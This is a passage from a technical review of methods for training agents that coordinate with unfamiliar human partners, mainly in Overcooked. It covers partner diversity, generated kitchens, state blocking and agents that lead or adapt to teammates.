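Mixed-play can also rule out a convention that people might use. Liang and colleagues ran CoMeDi in their kitchen with a choice of onion or tomato soup, and its partners never learned to use tomatoes. CoMeDi's objective discourages a set of partners that includes both an onion cook and a tomato cook, because the two can ruin a pot and be unable to recover. An agent trained with the resulting partners is unprepared for someone who makes tomato soup.

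### Partners with tastes of their own

A population may also contain no tomato cooks because onion soup is the faster way to score. Yu and colleagues designed a kitchen where both soups are possible but the tomatoes are far away. When they ran fictitious co-play there, every partner learned to cook only onions. The resulting agent ignored a partner who was collecting tomatoes and added onions to the same pot, which made the soup worthless.

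More seeds would not necessarily help, since tomato soup is simply worse by the game's official score. Yu and colleagues' method, hidden-utility self-play or HSP, gives each partner a private reward instead:

R_w(s, a, b) = w · φ(s, a, b)

Here φ records events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and w sets the partner's reward or penalty for each one. The program draws many sets of weights at random and trains a partner for each, alongside a teammate that pursues the official score. It then drops near-duplicates by comparing how often each event occurs. Half of the final 36 partners came from this process and half from MEP.

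The HSP researchers prove that a suitable hidden reward can produce any fixed way of playing, though not one that adapts. In practice the range is narrower, because the researchers choose which events the reward depends on. Within those limits, the method worked as intended. With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the HSP agent averaged 278 points, while agents trained by fictitious co-play, MEP and TrajeDi averaged between 16 and 23.

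### More partners from the same set

Instead of training more partners, a designer can get more out of the ones already trained. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, give the example of an agent learning to direct traffic with drivers who all stop at red and go at green. If the program swaps the colours the agent sees, and swaps its signals back before the drivers see them, the same drivers seem to follow a different code. The agent learns

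π* = the policy π that maximises the average of J(φ(π), ρ) over partners ρ and symmetries φ

Other-play uses the same relabelling to discourage arbitrary conventions, whereas this method uses it to teach the agent to cope with more of them. In Hanabi, relabelling can produce up to 120 versions of a single partner's colour code. Hammond and colleagues report scores up to 17% higher with unfamiliar partners from the same population. Like other-play, the method has no effect on Hanabi conventions based on rank.

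GAMMA, the generative model from Liang and colleagues, goes further by producing partners that were in nobody's training set. It learns from recorded games by maximising

average of log p(moves | z, history) − β · KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I))

One network, q, compresses a game into a short list of numbers, z, that represents a player's style. Another, p, predicts the player's moves from z and the game so far. The second term keeps the styles close to a standard bell curve, so a random draw from it usually produces a plausible player. A draw that falls between two recorded styles produces a partner that blends them.

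The model can only blend the behavior in its training data. When Liang and colleagues trained it on games between CoMeDi's partners in the kitchen with two soups, it didn't learn to use tomatoes either.

### Looking for partners the agent can't handle

Random draws waste much of the training on partners the agent already handles well. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, add a second learner to GAMMA, which searches the styles z for a partner ρ that maximises

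regret = J(ρ, ρ) − J(ρ, π)

where π is the agent in training. A high regret means that the partner scores well with its own copy but badly with the agent. As the agent improves with one partner, its regret falls and the search moves on to another. The generative model has learned only from cooperative games and stays frozen, so the search can't teach it a handshake.

Maximising regret works better than searching for the partner with the lowest score. When Chaudhary and colleagues searched by lowest score, they kept finding useless partners, including one that stood still in a corner. Such a partner also scores nothing when paired with a copy of itself, so the regret is zero.

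Their formula does have a blind spot. A partner that only ever fetches onions also scores nothing with its own copy, because neither of them serves the soup. It therefore offers no regret, even though people may well want to stick to one job. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, avoid this by comparing the agent with the partner's best response:

regret = J(ρ, BR(ρ)) − J(ρ, π)

The onion-fetcher now counts, because the best response to it would serve the soup. ROTATE alternates between training a new partner to maximise this regret and training the agent with all the partners generated so far. But ROTATE trains its partners as new networks rather than drawing them from a frozen model, so they can learn sabotage.

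A partial remedy is to add λ times J(ρ, BR(ρ)) to the partner's objective. Wang and colleagues prove that a partner which maximises the combined objective satisfies

J(ρ, BR(ρ)) ≥ (λ · R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

R_max is the most that any partner could earn with its best response, and R_min is the least that any partner could earn with the agent. If R_max is 200, R_min is 0 and λ is 3, the partner must be able to earn at least 150 with somebody.

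Even this requirement doesn't prevent sabotage, as Wang and colleagues show with a robot chef in a narrow kitchen. The robot cooks well but stops for the rest of the game if anyone comes too close. The best response to it is to keep away, which earns a high score, so the robot meets the requirement. But an agent that comes too close even once can earn nothing more, and learns little about cooking with anyone else. Such a robot might have learned to stop for safety, so Wang and colleagues define sabotage by what the training objective encourages and not by the behaviour alone.

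ROTATE measures both regret and competence from situations throughout the game, including those the agent brings about. A good score must still be possible from these situations on average. In a five-round game where one action loses a point and ends play, partners trained only on regret measured from the start of the game almost always chose that action in over a third of situations. ROTATE's partner almost never chose it.

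Agents trained with ROTATE had the highest average score with unfamiliar artificial partners in a foraging game and in four of five kitchens, all except Asymmetric Advantages. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, putting a moderate weight on the training partners' competence gave better results than a high weight, presumably because very accommodating partners leave the agent less to learn.

### Partners described in words

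All these measures of difference use moves, scores or events. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses descriptions in ordinary language. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, lists many more kinds of player than the method needs, such as one who specialises in putting onions in the pot, and then picks the best. To measure variety, the researchers convert each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and average the distances between these lists.

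The model then writes a short program for each kind of player. A model that can interpret images checks whether the program's play fits the description, and another model suggests corrections. The agent trains with the finished programs as fixed partners, and trains more often with those it does badly with.

In Overcooked, the PopGen agent divided its work fairly evenly among filling pots, starting them, collecting soup and serving it. The fictitious co-play agent never put an onion in a pot, because its training partners had mostly fetched onions themselves. It scored zero with its hardest partner, while the PopGen agent averaged 31 points with its own, although this varied widely between training runs. Four kinds of player seemed to be enough for this kitchen, since adding the fourth raised the average score by 34% and adding more helped little.

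PopGen had the highest average in all four games in the study, but in Overcooked its lead over CoMeDi was smaller than the variation between runs. The test partners and PopGen's training partners are all hand-written scripts, each with a clear habit, and this similarity may have favoured PopGen. Teiletche and colleagues say a study with people is still needed.

### Which differences helped with people

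BRDiv, the relabelling method, ROTATE and PopGen are supported only by tests with artificial partners. Of the methods tested with people, varying the partners' skill has the largest study, with 114 players. The table lists four other comparisons. Scoring differs between studies, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Training partners compared | People in the study | Average score with people |
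|---|---|---|
| Incompatible partners, with and without mixed-play | 25 | 3.68 and 2.48 in Coordination Ring |
| HSP partners and MEP partners | 60, over five kitchens | 383 and 321 in a kitchen with three pots |
| Partners from a generative model and the MEP partners it learned from | 80 | 88 and 64 in the kitchen with two soups |
| Generated partners chosen for high regret and generated partners drawn at random | 40 | 38% higher for high regret in the kitchen with two soups |

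In the first of these studies, CoMeDi's agent also did better than an expert human partner, with whom people averaged 3.25 (p = 0.045). Sarkar and colleagues then checked which of the agent's eight training conventions each player's behavior resembled. Twenty of the 25 players were closest most of the time to the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. Three were closest to the eighth and two to the third. No one followed a single convention throughout, so it helped to know several, but people seem to have made little use of most of the conventions that the method invented.

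Hidden preferences mattered mainly in kitchens where players could act on them. Yu and colleagues first let people play freely, and the players ranked the HSP agent as the most helpful. When people were then asked to score points, the HSP agent did no better than the others in two simple onion-only kitchens but was ahead in Counter Circuit. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, it was the only agent that ever correctly added a tomato to a pot someone had started with tomatoes, which it did about 1.4 times per game. Its score with people who preferred onions was about the same as the other agents'. These results are tentative because only about 12 people played in each kitchen. In the later study of CooT, people scored less with an HSP agent than with an MEP agent, so the benefit doesn't hold in every setting.

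High-regret partners also helped only in the harder kitchen. In Counter Circuit, the scores of agents trained with high-regret partners did not differ significantly from those of agents trained with random partners, perhaps because both groups were already close to the best possible score.

The studies suggest that training partners should differ in what they need from the agent. For example, a beginner needs more help, and a tomato cook needs different ingredients. Differences in the routes partners take through the kitchen seem to matter less. In the kitchen with three pots, people averaged 317 points with the fictitious co-play agent and 324 with the TrajeDi agent, so adding varied trajectories to varied seeds and skill levels barely raised the score.

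### Are human data still needed?

Strouse and colleagues argue that training without human data gives people a better partner and avoids the expense and possible privacy problems of collecting that data. Yu and colleagues compared recorded human games with games played by clones of human players, and found that the clones covered only a small part of what people did.

Liang and colleagues reached a different conclusion. In their study, the clone-trained agent beat the fictitious co-play agent, and the best agent combined artificial games with human records. They argue that as tasks become more complex, a set of separately trained partners can no longer cover all the strategies people might use.

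The two studies may disagree partly because each gave its losing method less to learn from than the other study did. Strouse and colleagues' training clone learned from about two and a half games per kitchen, while Liang and colleagues assumed a collection of 20 to 50. Liang and colleagues' fictitious co-play population seems to have started from 8 self-play agents instead of 32. Strouse and colleagues had found that starting from 8 gave 9.1 deliveries with the human proxy, compared with 10.6 for 32.

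Chaudhary and colleagues have since strengthened the case for artificial partners. They trained their generative model only on simulated play, and in the kitchen with two soups their agent did better with people than five earlier methods, including training with a clone. But the version of GAMMA they tested uses no human data, and they left out the version that does, which had done best in the earlier study. It is still unclear whether human data would improve their agent too.

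Methods that train without human data may still depend on people. Strouse and colleagues chose to use 32 partners after seeing how agents scored with a model trained to imitate human play. Yu and colleagues chose the events that their partners could like or dislike. PopGen relies on a language model that learned from human writing. In each case, human knowledge influenced which differences between partners were included.

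Records of human play are hardest to replace when people share a convention that they have no reason to choose based on the game alone. An artificial population may include that convention by luck, but an agent can't tell from the rules or the score that it is the common one. Strouse and colleagues themselves suggest combining varied partners with humanlike ones. Liang and colleagues' best agent did something close to this.

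## Does varying the task teach cooperation as well as varying the partner?

Most of these agents trained in one kitchen at a time. At the end of their 2019 paper, Carroll and colleagues speculated that a single agent that had to cook in arbitrary kitchens might need more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use. If so, self-play might be enough, without a human model or a partner population.

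Training with a population averages the return over partners in one kitchen, whereas self-play across kitchens averages it over kitchens. If J(π, ρ; m) is the expected return in kitchen m, the aim is to maximise

average of J(π, π; m) over kitchens m

The only partner in this formula is the agent itself, so any skill with strangers has to be a by-product.

### A new kitchen every game

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) first tested the idea in a small grid game. Two players start on opposite sides and earn points by standing on different goal squares. Ordinary self-play agents failed with partners from other training runs, as they usually do. An agent trained by fictitious co-play did better with new partners but failed when the squares moved. Jha and colleagues trained a third agent by self-play alone, moving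 the goals and starting squares every game. With unfamiliar partners, in an arrangement it had never seen, it scored 0.93 out of a possible 0.955.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and scatters onions, dishes, pots and serving counters along them so that the players can reach at least one of each. Half the time it also rotates the kitchen 90 degrees. The program rejects any kitchen that matches one of the original five, which the researchers kept for testing.

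In those five kitchens, the resulting agents scored higher in cross-play than agents trained there by self-play or fictitious co-play. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the fictitious co-play agents never earned a point. Jha and colleagues think that an agent trained in one kitchen memorises routines like "move to the third square from the left and interact". Such a routine is useless when the onions are elsewhere, so an agent that trains in many kitchens has to learn something closer to "take an onion to a pot".

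Varied kitchens also expose the agent to far more situations, which seems to matter for cooperation. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), self-play agents do badly with new partners in the original kitchens mostly because small differences in a partner's movements or timing put them in situations they have never seen. Clashing conventions contribute less to the problem.

Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play with the agents in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. People scored significantly more with the cross-environment agent than with a fictitious co-play agent, even though only the fictitious co-play agent had trained in the test kitchen. They scored even more with E3T, an agent that had trained there with a partially random copy of itself while learning to predict its partner's actions. But people rated the cross-environment agent as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T,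 and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suspect that giving way so readily lowered its scores, especially with people who were playing badly.

### Conventions that work in every kitchen

Varying a task's layout makes memorised routes useless, but some conventions work in every layout. In a second version of Jha and colleagues' grid game, the players could score on either a pair of green squares or a pair of pink ones. The cross-environment agent's score with new partners fell from 0.93 to 0.40, still ahead of fictitious co-play at 0.25. One possible reason is that "always go to green" and "always go to pink" both work in every layout, so varying the layout gives agents no reason to prefer the same colour.

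*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, a paper from November 2026, shows the problem more directly in a foraging game. The game is played on a grid with two goals, and the two players earn a reward only when both stay on the same goal. Agents trained with fixed goal positions failed when the goals moved, even with familiar partners. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions handled new positions but scored lower with new partners. When both the partner and the positions were new, they earned about half as much as an agent trained with both varied positions and varied partners.

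For example, one agent might learn to go to the more northerly goal and another to the more westerly one. Each rule works perfectly in self-play, wherever the goals are. But if the goals are placed at random, the more northerly goal is also the more westerly one only about half the time, so the two agents, when paired, would go to different goals the other half.

In Overcooked too, agents developed competing conventions even though the kitchen varied during training. The researchers trained eight agents by self-play across generated kitchens and compared their choices in the same situations. With an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some tended to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. The eight agents' moves had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.30, almost as high as the 0.31 for eight fictitious co-play partners trained separately for each kitchen.

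### Varying both at once

If self-play across kitchens produces agents with different conventions, those agents can serve as a partner population. However, when Jha and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety by training across kitchens with partially random partners, the average cross-play score in the original five kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They thought the combination probably needed larger networks and longer training.

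*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used frozen partners instead. The training program regularly froze a copy of the agent and added it to the set of partners. For each copy, it also listed the kitchens where the agent did worst with that partner, and returned to those more often. In a study with 20 people, the agent outscored three others that had also trained in varied kitchens, except in the hardest of five new kitchens. But its training partners were all earlier versions of itself, and the paper acknowledges that they offered little variety in strategy.

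You et al. found that choosing kitchens by low score worked better than choosing them by estimated regret, the opposite of what Chaudhary et al. found when searching for partners. The results may differ because Chaudhary et al.'s search could find a partner that just stood in a corner, whereas You et al.'s partners had all learned to cook, in kitchens that a program had checked were usable. A low score in You et al.'s kitchens was therefore more likely to mean that the agent still had something to learn.

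The November 2026 paper's method, cross-environment co-play, extends fictitious co-play to many kitchens. The frozen partners are early, middle and late copies of six agents that learned by self-play across generated kitchens, and a new agent trains with a different draw of partner and kitchen in each game. The new agent also has to predict what the game will look like one step later. Its objective is to maximise

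average of J(π, ρ; m) over partners ρ and kitchens m − λ · L

L = average of −log p(next situation | what the agent has seen, its own action)

L is large when the agent gives a low probability to what actually happens next, and λ sets how much L counts. Suppose the partner is standing at a pot, holding an onion. Whether the onion is in the pot at the next step depends on what the partner does, so the agent can't predict what happens next well without anticipating its partner. The part of the network that summarises the game so far feeds both the predictions and the choice of action, so what it learns about the partner can also guide the agent's play. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores.

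Cross-environment co-play had the highest average score in the five original kitchens, both in cross-play and with human proxies, although it had never trained in them. The single-kitchen methods in the comparison, including fictitious co-play, MEP and CoMeDi, had trained separately in each of the five. In 100 other generated kitchens, the single-kitchen methods failed, and cross-environment co-play again did better than cross-environment cooperation.

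In the human study, 73 people each played a short game with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. They scored significantly higher with the co-play agent than with any other. They also rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

This is good evidence that varying the partners helps beyond varying the kitchens, but it doesn't show by how much. Counting the steps used to train its six partners, co-play took about seven times as many training steps as cross-environment cooperation. Co-play also included the prediction task, and people never played with a version that lacked it. The study left out GAMMA, as well as E3T, which had scored higher than cross-environment cooperation when paired with people, so it is unclear whether co-play would beat the best single-kitchen methods.

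### Reading a partner's skill

The frozen partners ranged from barely trained to expert, which made it useful for the agent to infer how capable its partner was. To check whether it did, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal summary of the game, whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. The classifier did better than chance and became more accurate as the game went on. When the researchers ran the same test on a cross-environment cooperation agent, which had never trained with weaker partners in this way, accuracy did not improve during the game.

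The agent also acted differently with different partners. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent carries an onion, the top pot holds two, and the nearer pot on the right holds one. With an expert partner, the agent usually drops its onion in the nearer pot, apparently expecting the partner to bring the next one. With a barely trained partner, it tends to go to the top pot and finish that soup itself.

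The researchers applied the same classifier to games with people. Players it placed in the "late" group reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the groups matched experience only loosely. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores, possibly just because skilled players are easier to predict.

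### How new were the new kitchens?

Both cross-environment methods tested agents in kitchens they hadn't seen, but the generator used the same wall layouts as those kitchens. The agents had therefore practised in rooms of the right shape, with the equipment in different places. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test. Its training programs generate entire kitchens, including the walls, and the agents are then tested in the five original kitchens and in 32 mirrored, rotated or squeezed variants of a simple one.

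Almost every agent failed, even when paired with a copy of itself. Agents trained in random kitchens averaged 4 points in the five original kitchens, while agents trained in those five averaged 217. About a quarter of the random kitchens were impossible to cook in, and many others required long detours. Agents trained with the best method, in which a second program learns to design useful kitchens, averaged 13 points and delivered at least two soups in only 14.6% of games. With unfamiliar partners, they were often only slightly better than an agent that moved at random.

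In a 2025 revision, Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them in the 32 variants. The agents averaged 0.46 points, compared with 19.9 for the best method. Ruhdorfer and colleagues conclude that cross-environment agents learn strategies tied to the five original kitchens. They call this analysis preliminary, but it suggests that cross-environment training carries over only to kitchens much like those it used. It is weaker evidence about conventions, because an agent that can't deliver a soup when paired with a copy of itself hasn't reached the point where conventions matter.

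*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes a later method that creates practice partners of varying competence and habits during training, and favours those from which the agent can learn most. When a kitchen generator is available, the method can choose partners and kitchens together. The paper reports strong results on Ruhdorfer and colleagues' test.

### Closing off part of the kitchen

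Building new kitchens requires control over the environment, which designers may not have. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, leave the kitchen alone and instead penalise practice partners for entering certain situations. A partner's reward becomes

R̃ = R − α, if the next situation is blocked

R̃ = R, otherwise

In practice, the penalty grows gradually as the partner gets closer to the blocked situation. For example, a partner with a penalty on one side of the ring may learn to carry its onions round the other side. The agent receives the ordinary reward and is not told what its partner is avoiding. It practises half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself. The partners keep learning alongside the agent.

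Some situations can't sensibly be blocked. A partner that must never pick up a dish can't serve soup. The program therefore estimates how much the expected return falls when it blocks a situation s, and calls this ΔV(s). It chooses situations with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−β · ΔV(s))

β starts at 0, which makes every situation equally likely to be chosen, and rises to 1 during training. At 1, a situation where 2 more points are lost than in another is about one-seventh as likely to be chosen.

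Kang and colleagues tested state blocking in a game where four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with their own partners and 77 in cross-play, while agents trained with state blocking averaged 982 and 957. The next table gives average cross-play scores in Overcooked.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Cross-environment cooperation | State blocking |
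|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Fictitious co-play beat cross-environment cooperation in three of the four kitchens here, whereas Jha and colleagues found cross-environment cooperation ahead on average across all five. So it isn't settled, even in simulation, that agents learn more from varied kitchens than from varied partners. Kang and colleagues tuned state blocking for each environment but ran the rival methods as published, which probably increased state blocking's lead.

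State blocking falls between varying the task and varying the partner. Each blocked state changes the task slightly, but only for the partner, much as hidden-utility self-play gives each partner its own likes and dislikes. The agent therefore encounters partners who take different routes through the same kitchen. In Counter Circuit, leaving out those partners cut the cross-play score from 168 to 38.

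In a study with 40 people, the state-blocking agent scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery, and players rated it the smoothest to work with. These results complicate the earlier finding that differences in partners' routes matter little to people. Here the routes differ because something is in the way, so the agent may have to change its own plans. But the agent still trains in a kitchen with a fixed layout, so it would presumably do as badly as other single-kitchen agents if someone moved the pots.

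## What if the partner can adapt too?

Most of the frozen partners described so far stick to one convention, and an agent that trains with enough of them learns to fit in. Sriraman and colleagues argue that the agent becomes too willing to adapt. Each training partner is in effect a leader, so the agent learns to follow. It follows even when its partner's convention is poor and the partner could have switched to a better one, because none of its training partners would ever switch.

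In the matching game, for example, a match on A earns 10 points a round and a match on B earns 8. If the training partners that play B never switch, the agent's best response is to defer and keep playing B with them, and it correctly learns to do so. When it is then paired with a person who would happily have moved to A, it still plays B and earns 8 points a round instead of 10.

### When a trial pays

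Whether the agent should try A depends on how likely its partner is to follow. Suppose n rounds are left, the partner is playing B, and the agent plays A once. It scores nothing in that round. If the partner follows, the other n − 1 rounds pay 10 each. If not, the agent goes back to B and they pay 8 each. Writing p for the probability that the partner follows, the trial beats staying on B if

(n − 1) · [10p + 8(1 − p)] > 8n, which simplifies to p > 4/(n − 1)

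With 20 rounds left, the agent should try A if p is above about 0.21. With 10 rounds left, p has to exceed 0.44, and with 5 left the trial can at best break even.

This assumes that the agent finds out right after the trial whether its partner will follow. If it can find out only by playing A again, it loses two rounds instead of one when the partner refuses, and the threshold rises to 8/(n + 3), or about 0.35 with 20 rounds left.

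| Agent's policy, 20 rounds left | Partner follows | Partner sticks to B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on B | 160 | 160 |
| Try A, learn the answer at once | 190 | 152 |
| Try A, play it again to learn the answer | 190 | 144 |

Leading is less worthwhile when the partner is slow to switch. If the partner needs to see A three times in a row before it switches, leading helps only when p exceeds 0.76. If it needs to see A four times, leading gains nothing even when the partner is certain to follow.

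The same arithmetic determines what an agent learns in training. If more than about a third of the training partners that play B would follow the agent to A, trying A earns more on average. If the partners never switch, p is zero and deferring earns more.

### Leading a teammate step by step

Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein (2009), in *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team*, worked out how to lead a teammate whose rule the leader already knows. The teammate looks at the leader's last few actions, assumes that the leader will go on choosing them in the same proportions, and picks the best reply. In their example, the two share these payoffs:

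| | Teammate plays 0 | Teammate plays 1 | Teammate plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 0 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader plays 1 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Leader plays 2 | 0 | 33 | 40 |

The leader and its teammate start by both playing 0, for a payoff of 25, but would do best if both played 2, for a payoff of 40. The teammate may keep playing 0 because it doesn't know all the payoffs or doesn't trust the leader to do its part.

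Suppose the teammate remembers only the leader's last action. If the leader switches straight to action 2, the pair earns 25, then 0, then 40 every round after that. Compared with earning 40 every round, that loses 15 + 40 = 55 points. If the leader plays action 1 before switching to 2, the pair earns 25, 10 and 33 before reaching 40, and loses 15 + 30 + 7 = 52. The slower route is slightly better because the teammate's action is never completely mismatched with the leader's.

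With a teammate that weighs the last three actions, the jump is slightly better, losing 95 points compared with 96 for the gradual route. (The paper gives 106 for the gradual route, but it counts the opening round as a loss of 25 instead of 15.) Gradual leading is needed more often in larger games. With a teammate that remembers only one action, it was best from at least one starting point in 44 of 1,000 random games with three actions per player, and in 928 of 1,000 with ten.

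The theory assumes that the game lasts long enough for later gains to offset the early losses, and that the leader knows the teammate's rule with certainty. Planning also becomes much slower as the teammate's memory grows. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) found that with several teammates, the leader may be unable to reach the best joint action. It then has to settle for the best repeating cycle of actions it can bring about.

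### A robot that gives way to stubborn people

A robot working with a person has to estimate whether that person will follow its lead. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models this with a person and a robot carrying a table, which they can turn clockwise or anticlockwise. When the two disagree, the person switches to the robot's direction with probability α, called the person's adaptability. It ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who always does.

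*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to a robot arm that people steer with a joystick. The robot considers five values of α, from 0 to 1, and updates their probabilities as it watches the person. If all five start equally likely and the person's aim is clear, one refusal to switch lowers its average estimate of α from 0.5 to 0.25, and a second lowers it to 0.17.

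A robot moving a table with a stubborn partner has to give way, because the table won't move if they pull in opposite directions. A robot arm that a person directs with a joystick doesn't have to, because only the arm's own movements affect the task. If it were rewarded only for the result, it would ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore gave it an incentive to defer by deducting 0.32 points for each step on which it seemed to be pursuing a different goal from the person. The better goal was worth 11 points and the other 10, so a little over three steps of disagreement would cancel the gain from reaching the better one.

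In the experiment, 51 people each cleared two bottles off a table three times. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal. One robot always went for the better goal, another followed the person's choice, and the third used the estimate of α.

Twelve of the 16 people who worked with the robot that estimated α went along with its choice at least once, and nine did so on the last trial. Only 2 of 17 switched bottles when working with the robot that always followed them. People trusted the estimating robot significantly more than the one that always insisted (p = 0.010), and not significantly less than the one that always followed. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports similar benefits when people carried objects with a robot or passed a robot in a corridor.

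However, the second bottle was better only because the researchers had given it an extra point. The study shows that a robot can change people's choices without losing their trust, but it doesn't show that the people were better off.

### Partners who can follow some conventions

Nikolaidis and colleagues wrote their model of the person by hand. In ConventionPlay, published in 2026, Sriraman and colleagues instead train partners that can adapt, freeze them, and then train the agent with them. The method works in three stages.

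1. The program trains 30 or 40 agents by self-play, each with its own fixed convention. It then sorts them into groups by cross-play, so that agents in the same group work well together.
2. It trains a second set of partners, each as a best response to agents from some of the groups, but never from all of them. One partner may be able to follow conventions 1 and 4, and another conventions 2, 3 and 5.
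3. It freezes both sets and trains the final agent with all of them.

The second set distinguishes ConventionPlay from SyKLRBR, the layered method tested in Hanabi. In SyKLRBR, the adaptive partners learn to follow every convention in the set below them. An agent that trains with partners of mixed ability can't know in advance whether its partner will follow a better convention, so it has to try one and find out.

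Sriraman and colleagues tested this in three games. In the first, players choose one of eight actions in each of 20 rounds and try to match. In the second, they try to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, two agents build an object together in one of five ways, taking turns holding it and applying tools. The table gives average scores when every convention has a different value. The maximum score is 100, but many partners can't reach it because they don't know the best convention.

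| Game and partner | Fictitious co-play | SyKLRBR | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fixed partners | 37.4 | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| Matching, adaptive partners | 24.0 | 25.7 | 52.6 |
| Landmarks, fixed partners | 56.5 | 54.3 | 60.6 |
| Landmarks, adaptive partners | 53.7 | 53.1 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay, fixed partners | 38.9 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay, adaptive partners | 14.5 | 3.3 | 53.7 |

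Sriraman and colleagues summarise the results as gains of 10 to 50% with adaptive partners and losses of 0 to 5% with fixed ones. The loss was larger in a version of Task-Relay where only some conventions differed in value. ConventionPlay scored 74 there, and the best other method scored 81. When all conventions were equally good, leading had little benefit, and ConventionPlay did about as well as the other methods.

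The losses come from probing. When its partner was committed to the worst convention in the matching game, ConventionPlay spent three to six rounds trying better ones before it adopted the partner's convention, while most of the other agents adopted it within three. The researchers also tested adaptive partners that had to commit to their latest action after a set number of rounds. ConventionPlay did slightly worse than the leading rivals when that number was small, but it pulled further ahead as the number grew.

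The scores of 14.5 and 3.3 in Task-Relay reflect a deadlock in which two followers each wait for the other to commit to a way of building the object. An agent that works very well with partners that have a plan can therefore fail with a partner as accommodating as itself.

Sriraman and colleagues also tested hand-written partners that repeat one choice until the agent makes another that they can also make, then switch to that one. ConventionPlay again did best when the conventions differed in value, though by only a few points in the matching game. All the games had five to eight conventions, the researchers set how many the program should look for, and no people took part.

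### Ordering who adapts to whom

Two adaptive agents that learn together can fail to cooperate. In the matching game, if each copies the other's last choice and they start on different ones, they swap choices every round and never score. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Loftin and Oliehoek that no learning method can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner. Loftin and Oliehoek suggested ordering the agents so that each adapts only to those below it.

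NestRL does this with frozen partners. Hand-designed agents with fixed habits form the bottom level, the partners above them learn to adapt to those habits, and the final agent trains with these adaptive partners. Freezing each level also prevents an agent and its partner from inventing a private code together, because the partner can't learn it. Biswas and colleagues prove that no such code will emerge if the bottom level contains none and each learner finds an exact best response to at least two partners. Earlier results in Hanabi showed that agents trained on frozen levels can still pick up the quirks of the level below, especially if training finds only an approximate best response.

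NestRL was tested with 25 people in a version of Overcooked with three recipes. Each recipe needs an ingredient from both players, who can't talk, so they have to settle on one over repeated games. People succeeded more often with the NestRL agent than with the comparison agents, and found it more responsive. The agent had learned both to wait and to take the initiative. The study was small, but it provides better evidence than ConventionPlay that training with frozen adaptive partners helps agents cooperate with people.

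### Steering learned from recorded games

Agents can also learn to lead from records of people who weren't trying to lead anyone. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on recorded Overcooked games between people, without a simulator or practice partner. These records show how people react to what their partners do, whereas a behaviour clone responds to an agent the same way throughout a game.

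The method estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s from the reward r and the value of the best action in the next situation s′:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. This lets the agent combine pieces of different games. In one recorded game, someone puts a plate down on a counter by mistake. In another, someone picks up a plate that happens to be nearby and serves a soup. The second game makes "a plate near my partner" a valuable situation, and the first shows how to bring it about. The program also lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the records, so that it doesn't gamble on things nobody has tried.

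Hong and colleagues doubled the reward for soups that the human player delivered, because that player stood closer to the serving counter. The agent learned to leave a plate beside its partner and walk off. In one game, the partner dropped an onion to pick up the plate and serve the soup. Nobody in the records had passed a plate this way.

In a second experiment, soups made only of tomatoes earned double. The agent estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves and blocked the onions only while the partner seemed to be heading for them. Once the partner turned to the tomatoes, the agent went back to work. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, it scored about the same as the comparison agents, so its advantage with people came from changing how those people played. Only ten people took part in the tests.

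### What people think the agent is doing

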